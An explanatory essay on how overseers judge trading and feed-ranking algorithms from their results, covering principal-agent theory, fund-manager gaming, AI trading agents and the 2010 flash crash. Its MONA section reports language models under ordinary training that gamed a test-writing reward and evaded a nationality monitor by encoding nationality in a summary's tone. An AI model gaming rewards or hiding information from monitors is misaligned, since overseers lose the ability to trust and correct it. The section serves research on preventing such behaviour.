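# Human oversight of trading and content-ranking algorithms seen only through their results

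## What trading and ranking algorithms do, and what people see of it

A trading algorithm is a program that sets at least one parameter of an order to buy or sell, such as its timing, price or size, without a human choosing it. A ranking algorithm selects and arranges the posts, videos or products that a person sees on a platform. Firms use both because they work faster than any staff could and handle far more cases. That speed and volume also make them hard to supervise, because nobody can review each order or each arrangement of a feed. Both the people who have to check these programs and the people affected by them mostly infer how they work from their results.

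Two invented cases show what people see of these algorithms. A saver owns 200 shares that usually trade near $10. She has left a stop-loss order with her broker, an instruction to sell if the price falls to $9.50. One afternoon the price drops, which triggers the order, and her shares sell for an average of $8.475. Ten minutes later the price is $9.90. Her statement gives only the quantity, price and time of the sale. In the second case, a man who is facing an operation watches two videos about knee surgery, and within a week half of his feed is about knees. The feed doesn't show him what the platform predicted about him or which posts it left out.

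In this section, a decision is what the algorithm did, such as sending an order or computing a ranking, and the inputs it used. An outcome is what people experience as a result, such as a price move, a loss or the posts a user saw. The saver and the man see only outcomes. An overseer, meaning a person or body whose job is to check the system (the firm's own staff, a regulator or an outside auditor), often sees little more.

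### From market data to a trade

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 50,000 shares before the close without pushing up the price. Its broker runs an algorithm that aims for the day's volume-weighted average price, an average in which large trades count for more. The algorithm takes in data on recent trades and the prices at which others are offering to buy or sell. It uses these data to compute a signal, in this case a forecast of how the day's trading will be spread over the hours. If the forecast puts 8% of the volume in the next half hour, the algorithm schedules 4,000 shares for that period and splits them into small orders so that no single order reveals the fund's intention. A router then picks a trading venue for each order.

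Machine learning may be used at only one or two of those points. FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review from a standards body whose members are firms in the wholesale markets, gives this kind of algorithm as an example of limited AI use: learned models forecast price and volume, and ordinary code splits and schedules the order. The order must also pass pre-trade controls, which are automatic limits that can block it before it leaves the firm. FMSB lists maximum order sizes, price collars (which reject an order priced too far from the market) and limits on the firm's total position. These controls all run outside the AI layer, so they limit the damage a bad forecast can do.

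The order then reaches the order book, the list of buy and sell orders waiting at a trading venue. An order with a price limit waits there until someone takes the other side or its sender cancels it. A market order carries no limit and trades at once with whatever is waiting, best price first. A stop-loss order of the plain sort turns into a market order when the price touches the trigger, and this is how the saver lost her money. At the moment her order arrived, the waiting buyers wanted 50 shares at $9.40, 50 at $8.90 and 100 at $7.80. Her 200 shares went through all of them:

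(50 × 9.40 + 50 × 8.90 + 100 × 7.80) / 200 = 8.475

The venue followed its rules exactly. She would want to know who had been bidding $9.60 a minute earlier and withdrew, who sold enough to bring the price down to her trigger, and whether a program did either. Her own instruction also mattered, because a stop order with a minimum price of $9.30 would have sold 50 of her shares and left her holding the other 150.

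### From a post to a place in the feed

A large platform holds far more posts than it could score at every visit. A first stage, candidate selection, cuts them down to a manageable number, typically by drawing on the accounts a user follows and on posts that similar users liked. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how likely this user is to react in each of several ways. The score is a weighted sum of those estimates:

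score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight that the firm attaches to it, negative for reactions it wants to avoid. The program sorts the posts by score and usually applies some further rules, for instance against showing the same author twice running. With made-up numbers, three videos competing for the top of the man's feed might look like this:

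| Video | Finishes it (weight 2) | Comments (weight 8) | Hides it (weight −20) | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee surgery | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.90 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 1.10 | 1 |
| A cousin's wedding | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.001 | 0.60 + 0.48 − 0.02 = 1.06 | 2 |
| City council news | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.40 + 0.16 − 0.10 = 0.46 | 3 |

The knee video ranks first by a narrow margin. If the weight on comments were doubled, the wedding would rank first instead, by 1.54 to 1.50. The knee video could also lose first place with the weights unchanged. If the man had never watched those first two clips, and the model therefore put his chance of finishing the knee video at 0.15, its score would be 0.50 and it would drop to second. He can't tell from his feed whether an engineer's choice of weights or his own viewing history put the knee video first.

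A video at the top of the feed also gets more of his attention than one further down, and if he finishes a knee video, the next estimate for a knee video goes up. This feedback loop could plausibly fill a feed with a single subject, but a week in which many people happened to post about knees would look much the same to him.

### Why both count as economic agents

Economists use the word "agent" for anyone who acts with somebody else's resources. Trading and ranking algorithms fit that description, though they have no wishes of their own. Each pursues a measurable objective using other people's money or attention. The fund's algorithm is meant to keep the cost of 50,000 shares close to the day's average. The feed's program maximises a sum of predicted reactions, using an evening the man might have spent on something else.

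The standard difficulty with agents is hidden action, the situation in which an overseer sees an agent's results but not what it did. An insurer sees the accident and not the driving. In symbols,

y = f(a, e)

where y is the outcome, a is the agent's decision and e is everything else that bears on the result. An overseer who has only y cannot in general work back to a, because a bad decision in calm conditions and a sound one in rough conditions can end in the same loss.

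With human agents the usual worry is shirking or self-dealing. A program does neither. It pursues the objective that its firm wrote down, so the gap to watch is the one between that objective and what the saver or the viewer would have wanted. (The firm is an agent too, with its own revenue to think of.)

To judge a decision, an overseer also needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the algorithm had acted differently or been absent. For the three videos, simple arithmetic was enough to work this out because the table listed every weight and estimate. The counterfactual is harder to work out in markets. If the fund's algorithm had held back its orders, other traders would have seen a different order book and sent different orders, so an overseer who varies a cannot assume that e stays the same.

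### Who sees what

How much of the decision is hidden depends on where a person stands.

| | Trading | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Operating firm | Its own data, signals, orders, cancellations and trades; not the strategies of other firms | Candidates, estimates, weights, positions and each user's reactions; not what users would have done with another feed, unless it runs an experiment |
| Regulator | Records of orders and trades from many firms; code and reasoning only on request | What the firm reports and what the law allows the regulator to demand; as a rule, no running record of individual rankings |
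| Outside researcher | Public prices, quotes and trades, usually without the names of the parties | Public posts, feeds that volunteers share, feeds that test accounts receive |
| Affected person | Own order, the price it got, the public price | Own feed in its final order, sometimes with a short label on why a post appears |

Regulators have much better information about trading than about ranking. In the United States, exchanges and brokers must record and report order and trade data to the Consolidated Audit Trail, a central database that helps regulators enforce the securities laws. On 20 November 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) proposed taking direct control of the database and keeping substantially the same information in it. The SEC has already stopped the reporting of personal identifiers. Regulators can use these records to establish what a firm ordered and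 when, but the records do not include the forecast that led to the order, which is half of the decision as defined above.

The operating firm has the fullest view of decisions because it can log every input and output, but it may still not understand how the model reached them. FMSB expects attempts to explain the inner workings of complex models to "face practical limits", and it wants firms to put more effort into monitoring outputs, with independent controls in proportion to the risk. A bank's staff who follow that advice would judge the system largely by its results, much as the saver does, but they see all the outcomes instead of one and can switch the system off.

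### How far AI agents trade on their own

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out sequences of actions, such as placing trades, without a person approving each one. The pension fund's algorithm, which combines a schedule with a forecast, is not an agent. Nobody writes out an agent's steps in advance, so an overseer has less of a decision rule to ask for.

Professional firms seem to give AI little direct control over trading. FMSB's practitioners reported in February 2026 that AI mostly feeds estimates into larger trading systems, that none of those systems is fully autonomous, and that they knew of no generative AI used directly in trading. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) reports similar results from a survey of firms by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, and national authorities. The survey, conducted in the third quarter of 2025, counted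 836 uses of AI, of which ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading. Agents were involved in 17% of all uses, mostly for internal work, and only 5% of all uses were highly autonomous. The sample is thin for high-frequency trading, however. Only eight of the 728 responses came from the Netherlands, home to several of Europe's largest high-frequency traders, while 319 came from Portugal and Malta.

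On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, judged in *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026) that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research. She added that this could change quickly, and raised the idea of market-wide ways to stop faulty agents. She cites the FMSB review for her judgement on current use, so the two are one piece of evidence, and that evidence comes from firms with an interest in appearing to be in control.

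Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, published on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. The survey covers financial services generally, so it does not show how many of those agents are involved in trading orders. According to HeadTopics' *Bank of England warnt vor Risiken autonomer KI in der Finanzstabilität*, firms do not yet regard AI as critical to their business.

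Officials sound more worried about the future. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, in its November assessment, examined what happens when agents at different institutions respond to similar information. In guidance issued on 24 November, the FCA told firms to show that they understand how much autonomy their systems have. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* adds that banks already use agents to initiate transactions and make investment decisions, but it gives no figures. Set against the surveys, this is weak evidence that such use is widespread.

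*Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) reported on 20 November that traders expect the risk of rogue AI agents, and the value of human relationships, to keep them in work for a while, though they have a personal interest in that view. In *FILS US 2026*, Barnes (2026) reported hearing, while preparing panels for a bond-market conference in Boston, that firms are experimenting but that live use in core investment and trading work remains limited. Barnes also suspected that firms on panels describe the more conservative part of what they are building.

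Retail brokers have moved faster than the banks. In late May 2026 Robinhood, an American brokerage app, began letting customers connect outside AI agents. These agents can pursue a strategy with the money in a dedicated account without a human approving each transaction. The Information reported that customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, or about one for every 400 of Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. That figure doesn't measure how much the agents trade. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* found similar products at several competitors, some with stricter controls. Public requires customers to approve an agent before it goes live, and Coinbase's users set limits on trade size and spending.

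Robinhood sends customers a push notification after every trade, which tells them the outcome. The company states that it does not control, supervise or audit the agents that customers connect. According to Finder's *What happens to your money*, Robinhood's support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did, but the customer bears the loss. The disclosures of all five platforms in that comparison put investment risk on the customer. Here, the items in the top row of the table above are split between two companies. The broker has the orders, the AI provider has the exchange with the model that led to them, and neither has taken on the job of checking the two together.

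That gap prompted Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats to send 13 questions to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, on 23 June 2026, with a deadline of 31 July. They asked whether the Commission had required or recommended position limits, trade approval or transaction logs, whether a customer's use of an outside agent relieves the broker of its duties to supervise and keep records, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They wrote that the output of such systems can be hard to predict, reproduce and audit. The blog elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply by 13 August. In October the director of the SEC's Investment Management Division told advisers not to wait for guidance, which might come "too limited and too late" (Jarvis, 2026).

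Some trading agents are run by private individuals. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a commentary from April 2026, a hydrologist with no trading experience describes building an agent that trades around the clock, unsupervised, on Polymarket and Kalshi, prediction markets where people bet on future events. The commentary also relays an estimate that AI agents operate more than 30% of the wallets on Polymarket, but that figure is second-hand, and prediction markets are a poor guide to share trading. Its complaint about measurement is stronger, because official surveys go to regulated firms and so miss private individuals. According to the hydrologist, only the AI companies whose models these agents call can count them.

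## How much a result can tell an overseer about the decision behind it

An overseer who sees only a result can still learn something about the decision behind it. How much she learns depends on how different the result would have been under another decision. Economists studied this problem for the cases of employers and insurers in the 1970s, and most of what they found also applies to programs.

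### The hidden-action model

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out how a principal, the person who hires an agent, should pay him under hidden action. The agent picks an action a, which Holmstrom mostly treats as effort. Chance then plays its part, and both sides see an outcome x in money. (Holmstrom keeps the letter y for any further signal.) The principal can't base pay on a, so she offers a pay rule s(x) that depends on the outcome. She wants the rule that leaves her the most on average, under two constraints. The agent must expect at least what he could get elsewhere, and the action she is counting on must be the one he would pick for himself once he knows the rule. If she is risk-neutral, meaning that only averages matter to her, and he dislikes risk, the best rule satisfies

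1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ · f_a(x; a) / f(x; a)

at every outcome x, within the limits of what each side can pay.

On the left, u is the value the agent puts on money, and u′ is what one more dollar is worth to him. An extra dollar matters less to him as his pay rises, so the left side rises with his pay. On the right, f(x; a) is the probability density of outcome x when he takes action a, and f_a, its derivative with respect to a, is how much more likely x becomes if he tries a little harder. The number λ comes from the first constraint and sets the general level of pay, while μ comes from the second and sets how strongly pay reacts to results. Holmstrom proved that μ is positive whenever the agent dislikes effort and effort shifts the outcome upwards, so a principal who can't see the action always makes the agent's pay depend partly on luck.

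The ratio f_a/f, which is the derivative of log f with respect to the action a, contains everything that x can reveal about the action. The outcome is more typical of greater effort when the ratio is positive and less typical when it is negative. When the ratio is zero, a small change in effort doesn't change how likely the outcome is, so an overseer learns nothing from it. Holmstrom interprets the ratio as how strongly x alone suggests that the agent did something other than what the principal assumed. He admits in a footnote that this isn't quite accurate, because a principal who believes the model already knows what a rational agent will do under her pay rule. She ties pay to the ratio to keep that action worthwhile for him. The overseer of a trading or ranking program usually doesn't know what the program did, so she does have to infer it from the result.

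Holmstrom's worked example is a repairman whose effort equals the average time a machine runs before it breaks down. With Holmstrom's numbers, the best pay rule is s(x) = (1/4 + x/2)², where x is the time the machine actually runs. The repairman gets 1/16 if the machine breaks at once, 1/4 if it lasts for the average time of 1/2, and 1 if it lasts three times as long. If the principal could watch him, he would get a flat 1/4 and put in an effort of 1. Under the results-based rule, he puts in an effort of only 1/2 and bears the risk of bad luck.

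### Which further signals are worth having

Suppose both sides can also see a signal y, such as a report on which part of the machine failed. Holmstrom proved that y can make both of them better off if and only if it is informative, which means that nobody can split the joint density into

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

When the split works, the action a appears only with x, not with y. Someone who knows x then learns nothing more about a from y, so basing pay on y would only add randomness.

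The report on the failed part is informative. If a component outside the repairman's control broke first, the best rule pays him more for the same running time. The day's move in the whole market is similarly informative about the pension fund's trading algorithm. The algorithm barely affects the market, but an overseer can use the move to subtract the market's share from the fund's costs. A log of the orders the algorithm sent is also informative, but a second statement computed from the same trade prices adds no information.

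In this model, even the most casual supervision has some value if it costs nothing, though the theorem doesn't quantify that value. Holmstrom mentions two ways to save money on supervision: investigating only when the outcome is bad enough, and investigating at random.

Harris and Raviv (1979) identified cases in which monitoring an agent gains nothing, including when the agent is risk-neutral. That case requires the agent to bear the whole result, including losses. A program's lack of risk aversion is therefore not enough reason to leave it unmonitored, because the program can't pay for a loss, and a firm that runs it with customers' money usually pays for only part of one.

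### How slowly a track record builds up

Take an overseer who wants to know whether a trading strategy earns anything beyond luck. Suppose it makes m a year more than a safe investment on average, with a standard deviation of σ. Its annual Sharpe ratio is S = m/σ. After T years of independent returns, the measured average has a standard error of σ/√T. Dividing the average by its standard error gives the t-statistic, and by convention a value of about 2 makes luck alone an unlikely explanation. The expected value is

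m / (σ/√T) = S√T

With S = 0.5 it reaches 2 after 16 years. Even then, about half of such strategies would score below 2, since that is only their average score. To recognise four out of five of them, an overseer would have to wait roughly 32 years.

Dividing the record into shorter periods doesn't help. A year has about 252 daily returns, but the daily Sharpe ratio is smaller than the annual one by a factor of √252, so the two effects cancel. A firm with a higher annual ratio can pass the test with a shorter record. One that makes thousands of small and nearly independent trades a day might have a ratio of 10, and its profits would pass in about two weeks. Profits are therefore decent evidence of whether a high-frequency strategy makes money, but they don't show how. Some audits use market data to calculate more than total profit, such as calibrated regret, which is how much more a seller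 would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best substitute. Frequent retraining shortens the record for each model. If a firm with S = 0.5 replaces its model every six months, each version's record has an expected t-statistic of about 0.35.

The calculation also assumes that the returns so far are a fair sample of those to come. Consider a strategy that gains 1% in a month with probability 0.99 and loses everything with probability 0.01. Its expected monthly return is

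0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 100% = −0.01%

Yet the chance of five years without a loss is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and an investor who stayed in for such a run would gain 82%. This record would look perfect in a t-test because the returns never vary.

Suppose an overseer can't tell whether she is looking at this strategy or at a sound one that really does earn 1% every month. The sound strategy is certain to produce the clean record, while the dangerous one produces it with probability 0.547. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds in favour of the sound strategy by 1/0.547, or 1.83. That raises her confidence in it from 50% to 65%, or from 10% to 17% if she started out thinking that such steady gains are rare. Each clean month multiplies the odds by only 1.01, so going from 50% to 95% would take more than 24 years. A crash would show that the strategy is the dangerous one, but by then the money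 is gone, so a rule of investigating only after bad outcomes fails here.

The sound strategy in that comparison is also unrealistically good, because a genuine strategy has losing months. With normally distributed returns and an annual Sharpe ratio of 1, it would make money in about 61% of months and have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of sixty winning months in a row. If an overseer has that level of skill in mind, a spotless five-year record is a strong reason to suspect a hidden risk of ruin, which she could confirm in an afternoon by looking at the positions.

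### Imitating a skilled manager

Foster and Young (2007) showed in *The Hedge Fund Game* that an unskilled manager with access to an options market can match whatever returns a skilled manager produces, with a known probability and without knowing how the skilled manager does it.

Suppose the target is to earn 10% more in a year than a safe investment, and the mimic has $100 million. He sells options that each pay $1 if a share index falls below a certain level within a short period. He picks the level so that each option is worth 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9 cents. Selling 110 million of them brings in $10 million, so he holds $110 million, just enough to pay every buyer. If the index stays above the level, he keeps all the money and meets the target. If it falls below, he has to pay everything to the buyers. Under Foster and Young's assumptions about prices, the chance of that is at most the option's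 price, about 9%. He can repeat the sale every year, and the chance that the fund survives a decade is at least 1/1.1¹⁰, or 38.6%.

The usual hedge-fund fee is 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the excess return. With that fee and a safe rate of 5%, a skilled manager who starts with $100 million earns more than $80 million over ten years. A mimic, who adds nothing on average, can expect to earn more than $40 million in fees.

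Foster and Young then considered the standard remedies. A high-water mark, which allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, doesn't stop the mimic, because his fund sets a new peak every year until it collapses. If investors hold back the bonus for ten years, a mimic whose fund survives collects $43.3 million. Foster and Young give that figure as the expected value, but they leave out the risk of collapse. With a 38.6% chance of survival, the expected bonus is about $16.7 million. The mimic also collects the 2% fee each year until the fund collapses, and the scheme costs him almost nothing to run, so the delay is a weak deterrent. Making the manager invest his own money doesn't change the ratio between the mimic's earnings and the skilled manager's.

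Penalties also fail, because a deposit large enough to keep out the mimic keeps out the skilled manager too. Suppose the manager must put up a deposit of δ for each dollar in the fund and forfeits it if the fund collapses. Let P be the factor by which excess returns multiply the fund, and φ the fee. A skilled manager could invest the deposit on his own account, so he takes the job only if φ > δ(P − 1). The mimic succeeds with probability 1/P, so he takes it only if φ/P > δ(1 − 1/P). Multiplying the second condition by P gives the first, so the two conditions are equivalent.

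In the published version of their paper, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), Foster and Young concluded that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from mimics based on past returns alone. Postponed bonuses and clawbacks still leave room for gaming unless investors can also see positions and strategies. The result assumes that the mimic doesn't mind risk, but a manager who values a long career might refuse to gamble it each year. Foster and Young answer that he could start several funds with independent bets, so that his total income would be close to the average. They concede that an auditor who discovered the basic form of the mimic's strategy might not accept it, which is an argument for looking at positions.

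The mimic need not be a fraud, since Foster and Young include managers who believe in their own talent after a run of luck, and investors lose just as much with them. A program that learns from monthly returns could probably end up selling the same kind of disaster insurance without anyone intending it, because the strategy earns good returns until the crash. Limits on what an agent may hold can prevent trading that fees alone would not. *Portfolio Performance and Agency*, a theoretical study of fund managers' contracts, finds that trading restrictions are essential because managers could otherwise trade in ways that undo the incentives in their fees.

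### Tasks that the score leaves out

A fund at least has a figure for its main purpose. Many jobs have several parts, and some of them leave no usable figure behind. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, let the agent divide his attention among several tasks, each of which the principal measures with more or less error, or not at all. With two tasks the pay rule is

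w = α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + β

where x₁ and x₂ are the measured results, α₁ and α₂ the rewards per unit, and β a fixed wage. If the agent's cost depends only on his total attention, a higher α₁ draws attention away from the second task. The principal could raise α₂ to match, but that is useless if she can't measure the second task. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the best contract can then be a fixed wage, even though a good measure of the first task exists. More generally, the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the reward for any one of them should be. Their example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of the idea expected teachers to drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and clear speaking.

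A ranking program fits this model closely, because a feed has only one first place and whatever goes there pushes something else down. The score in the knee-surgery example gave no weight to whether the man learned anything true about his operation or later wished he had gone to bed, so a video that would serve him better ranks below one he is slightly more likely to finish. This does little harm when people finish what they value. The theory can't predict how often what people finish differs from what they value, so that has to be measured in experiments on real feeds.

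Some of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies suit ranking algorithms better than others. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage is a feed in order of posting, which removes the incentive to chase reactions but also the benefit of selection. A salaried teacher still teaches out of habit or conscience, but a program with nothing to maximise does nothing useful. Their other suggestions are easier to apply. They treat constraints as a substitute for rewards when performance is hard to assess, and a platform could cap the number of posts on one subject. They also advise employers to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so a platform might give health information to a team whose pay doesn't depend on engagement.

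### When watching makes decisions worse

In the models so far, a principal never loses by seeing more, but *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2004) describes a case in which she does. The agent is an expert, such as a fund manager, who cares only about seeming able, because the investor decides on that basis whether to keep him. No contract ties his pay to results, and he doesn't know whether he is good at his job.

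In Prat's example, either blue chips or small technology firms will do better this year, with equal probability, and half of all managers are good. A good manager's private signal is always right in a technology year but no better than a coin toss in a blue-chip year. A bad manager's signal is no better than a coin toss in any year. If the investor sees only whether the choice paid off, the manager does best by following his signal. A good manager is then right with probability 3/4 and a bad one with probability 1/2, so the investor gets the right choice with probability 5/8.

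The investor might also see the portfolio. If managers still followed their signals, she would give a manager who bought technology shares a 2/3 chance of being good if those shares did better than blue chips, and 1/2 if they did worse. She would give a manager who bought blue chips a 1/2 chance if that choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Buying technology shares makes a manager look at least as good in either kind of year, so even a manager whose signal points to blue chips buys technology shares. The choice is then right only half the time, and the investor learns nothing about which managers are good.

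The damage arises only when one signal is much better evidence of ability than the other. If good managers misread blue-chip years at most a quarter of the time, managers would still follow their signals under observation, and the investor would gain by looking. Holmstrom's principal avoids the problem because she can commit in advance to a pay rule that gives each signal its proper weight, but Prat's investor can't stop herself from changing her opinion of the manager. She also gains most from looking afterwards in the cases where a promise not to look would help most.

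Prat's evidence from real funds is suggestive at best. He cites Lakonishok and colleagues, who found that the shares held by American pension funds did worse than those held by mutual funds. Pension funds' clients question managers about strategy, while mutual-fund investors mostly see returns. The finding fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

Prat also found that showing an investor the manager's actions is safer when she is more likely to observe their consequences, because a manager who fakes a bold call then risks a visible failure. He infers that a decision should stay private until people can judge its effects. But Fox and Van Weelden found in *Costly transparency* that seeing consequences can also leave the principal worse off. When one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other, an expert who knows that his results will come out may lean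 too far towards whatever is most likely. Trading has this imbalance, since missing a small gain costs far less than a rare collapse.

Prat's argument for judging by results is strongest where results arrive soon and the expert knows things that the overseer would only second-guess. A high-frequency trader's ability to make money is a reasonable example. The argument is weak for the strategy with the 1% chance of ruin, because the ruin may not happen for decades and the overseer can't wait that long. It also fails where the score leaves out what matters, and where the conduct itself is the offence, since an order can be unlawful whether or not it made money. A workable compromise is to record decisions as the firm makes them, open most of the records only after the results are in, and enforce position limits from the start.

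### Rewarding results or approving steps in training

Inspecting the log of a program that is in use and no longer learns can't change how the program behaves, although the staff who build the next version may become more cautious. During reinforcement learning, however, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to receive more, so its behavior depends on how its developers judge it. They can reward the final result or have an overseer approve each step.

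Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a way of doing the second at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning picks each action to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

and MONA picks it to maximise

reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The overseer's approval is a forecast of how useful a step will be, made without seeing what the step leads to. The program can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer finds sensible. Training does not reward it for using an early step to set up a later trick.

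Two of the experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model. In one, the model read a description of a programming problem, wrote ten test cases, and then wrote code that earned reward for passing them. A separate model checked that each test was correct, but not that the tests together covered the problem. The model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests under ordinary training. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. MONA produced lower measured reward but better code. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

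In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's cash flow pointed to the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Ordinary training produced a model that scored higher than was possible without using nationality, while its monitoring penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. It had learned to describe the same finances in a warmer or cooler tone depending on the applicant's nationality. When the researchers switched the nationalities and changed nothing else, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model reached about the best score possible without nationality, and the switch did not affect its performance.

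Both methods received the same rewards at each step, but ordinary training also credited the earlier step with the reward for the final result, so scoring the steps did not prevent the trick. The trick also returned when the researchers based approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the decision-maker finish each loan case and used its score as the approval, and the model learned to pass nationality to that copy through the tone of its summary.

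A further test, closer to markets, was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this, at times signalling a high limit with an opening bid of 0.0001 and a low limit with 0.01. But they settled into bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Farquhar and colleagues suspect a problem with the learning setup.

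These experiments show that the mechanism exists but provide little evidence of how common it is. The researchers designed the tasks to invite cheating, and each language-model task had only two steps. MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit into a single step, such as flattering the user. In 2025, Liang and colleagues proposed a nearly opposite remedy for flattery, in which human judges see a simulation of what the advice would lead to. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback brings back the reward for multi-step tricks. They also expect MONA to reduce performance somewhat, and they advised against using it on the systems of January 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. Models have become much more capable since then, so this advice should be reconsidered.

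Under approval of steps, a trading program's risk staff would score each proposed position on what they can foresee, without knowing what it later earned. The program could still sell disaster insurance, because the sale is a single step and the premium arrives at once. Reviewers would have to understand the option and mark it down to prevent this. They would also give no credit to a good strategy that they couldn't follow, which would deliberately produce the conformity Prat describes. Farquhar and colleagues accept that drawback where developers can trust neither the measure of results nor their own ability to judge unfamiliar strategies. They suggest making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. On a feed, a step might be one change to the ranking rules.

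## Reconstructing the cause of a market crash

After a crash, an overseer has to explain a single outcome. She can't average out luck over many results, as she could with a track record, and many different sequences of decisions could have produced the same prices. She has to find the orders that produced them and then judge how prices would have moved without some of those orders. American regulators tried to do both after 6 May 2010, when share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. They found the orders, but the cause is still disputed.

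### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, described that day's events in a joint report. Investors were already worried about the European debt crisis, and at about 1 p.m. New York time the euro began to fall sharply. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company, which newspapers soon named as Waddell & Reed, started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion to limit losses on shares it already owned. The E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so its price broadly follows the stock market. It trades on a single electronic platform run by the Chicago Mercantile Exchange.

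The company's algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how little time the sale took. If traders exchanged 20,000 contracts in one minute, it would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If volume then rose to 50,000 only because fast traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 4,500, as if there were more buyers.

High-frequency traders and other intermediaries bought the first contracts. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought cheap futures and sold the matching shares and funds, so the selling spread to the stock market. By 2:45:28 the algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts. The remaining buy orders in the E-mini order book totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds.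 When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders, including stop-loss orders like the saver's, came from small investors. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08, and the main indices closed about 3% down.

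### From the chart to the orders

Investigators first collect the records of every venue. Twelve days after the crash, the two regulators published 151 pages of preliminary findings. Euromoney's *FX comment* (2010) reported that the SEC had by then analysed trades in more than 19 billion shares, along with the best quotes for over 7,800 securities on each exchange in each millisecond. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, about 250 firms had traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., and one of them had only sold between 2:32 and 2:51. The regulators couldn't yet say whether the futures had pulled down the shares or the other way round. Their final report came on 1 October, nearly five months after the crash. (The Consolidated Audit Trail didn't exist yet.)

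To work out the order of trades in different markets, investigators need records from synchronised clocks. A signal takes about four milliseconds to travel from Chicago, where the futures trade, to the data centres in New Jersey that handle most share trading. Suppose a futures sale in Chicago prompts a share sale in New Jersey five milliseconds later, but the New Jersey clock runs ten milliseconds slow. The records will put the share sale five milliseconds before the futures sale, and an investigator who trusts them will conclude that the share sale came first and could not have been a response to the futures sale.

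The problem is smaller within one venue. The E-mini records that Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) studied in *The Flash Crash* gave times only to the nearest second, but a sequence number showed the order of trades within each second. The article also mislabels the joint report's 2:32 p.m. as Chicago time, which would put the sale an hour late, though the authors' own calculations use the right time.

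Next, investigators match orders to accounts. The public feed of E-mini prices and quantities leaves out the traders' identities, but the exchange gives the CFTC a record with an account identifier for each buyer and seller. More than 15,000 accounts traded the contract between 3 and 6 May. Investigators can't tell from an account number what its owner was trying to do, so Kirilenko and colleagues sorted the accounts by how they traded.

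Intermediaries are traders who buy and sell all day without building up a large position. An account counted as one if it traded at least ten contracts on one of the three days before the crash and, on average over those days, stayed within two limits. Its position at the close could be at most 5% of its daily volume, and its position during the day could typically differ from that closing position by at most 0.5% of volume. An account that traded 10,000 contracts a day could therefore finish up to 500 contracts up or down, but during the day it typically had to stay within about 50 contracts of its closing position. The 16 most active intermediaries were classed as "High Frequency Traders" and the others as "Market Makers". Accounts that ended a day with a net position of at least 15% of their volume were classed as fundamental buyers or sellers, a group that probably consists mostly of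 large investors.

The researchers identified intermediaries from trading before 6 May, so the group could still include firms that behaved differently on the day. If they had used 6 May itself, a firm that usually kept its position small but took on a large one in the crash would have dropped out of the group, and the average for the remaining firms would have looked normal. The cut-offs are still a matter of judgement, although Kirilenko and two researchers from outside the team found a similar grouping in 2013 with a machine-learning method that doesn't need cut-offs.

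### Coming first, being necessary and being at fault

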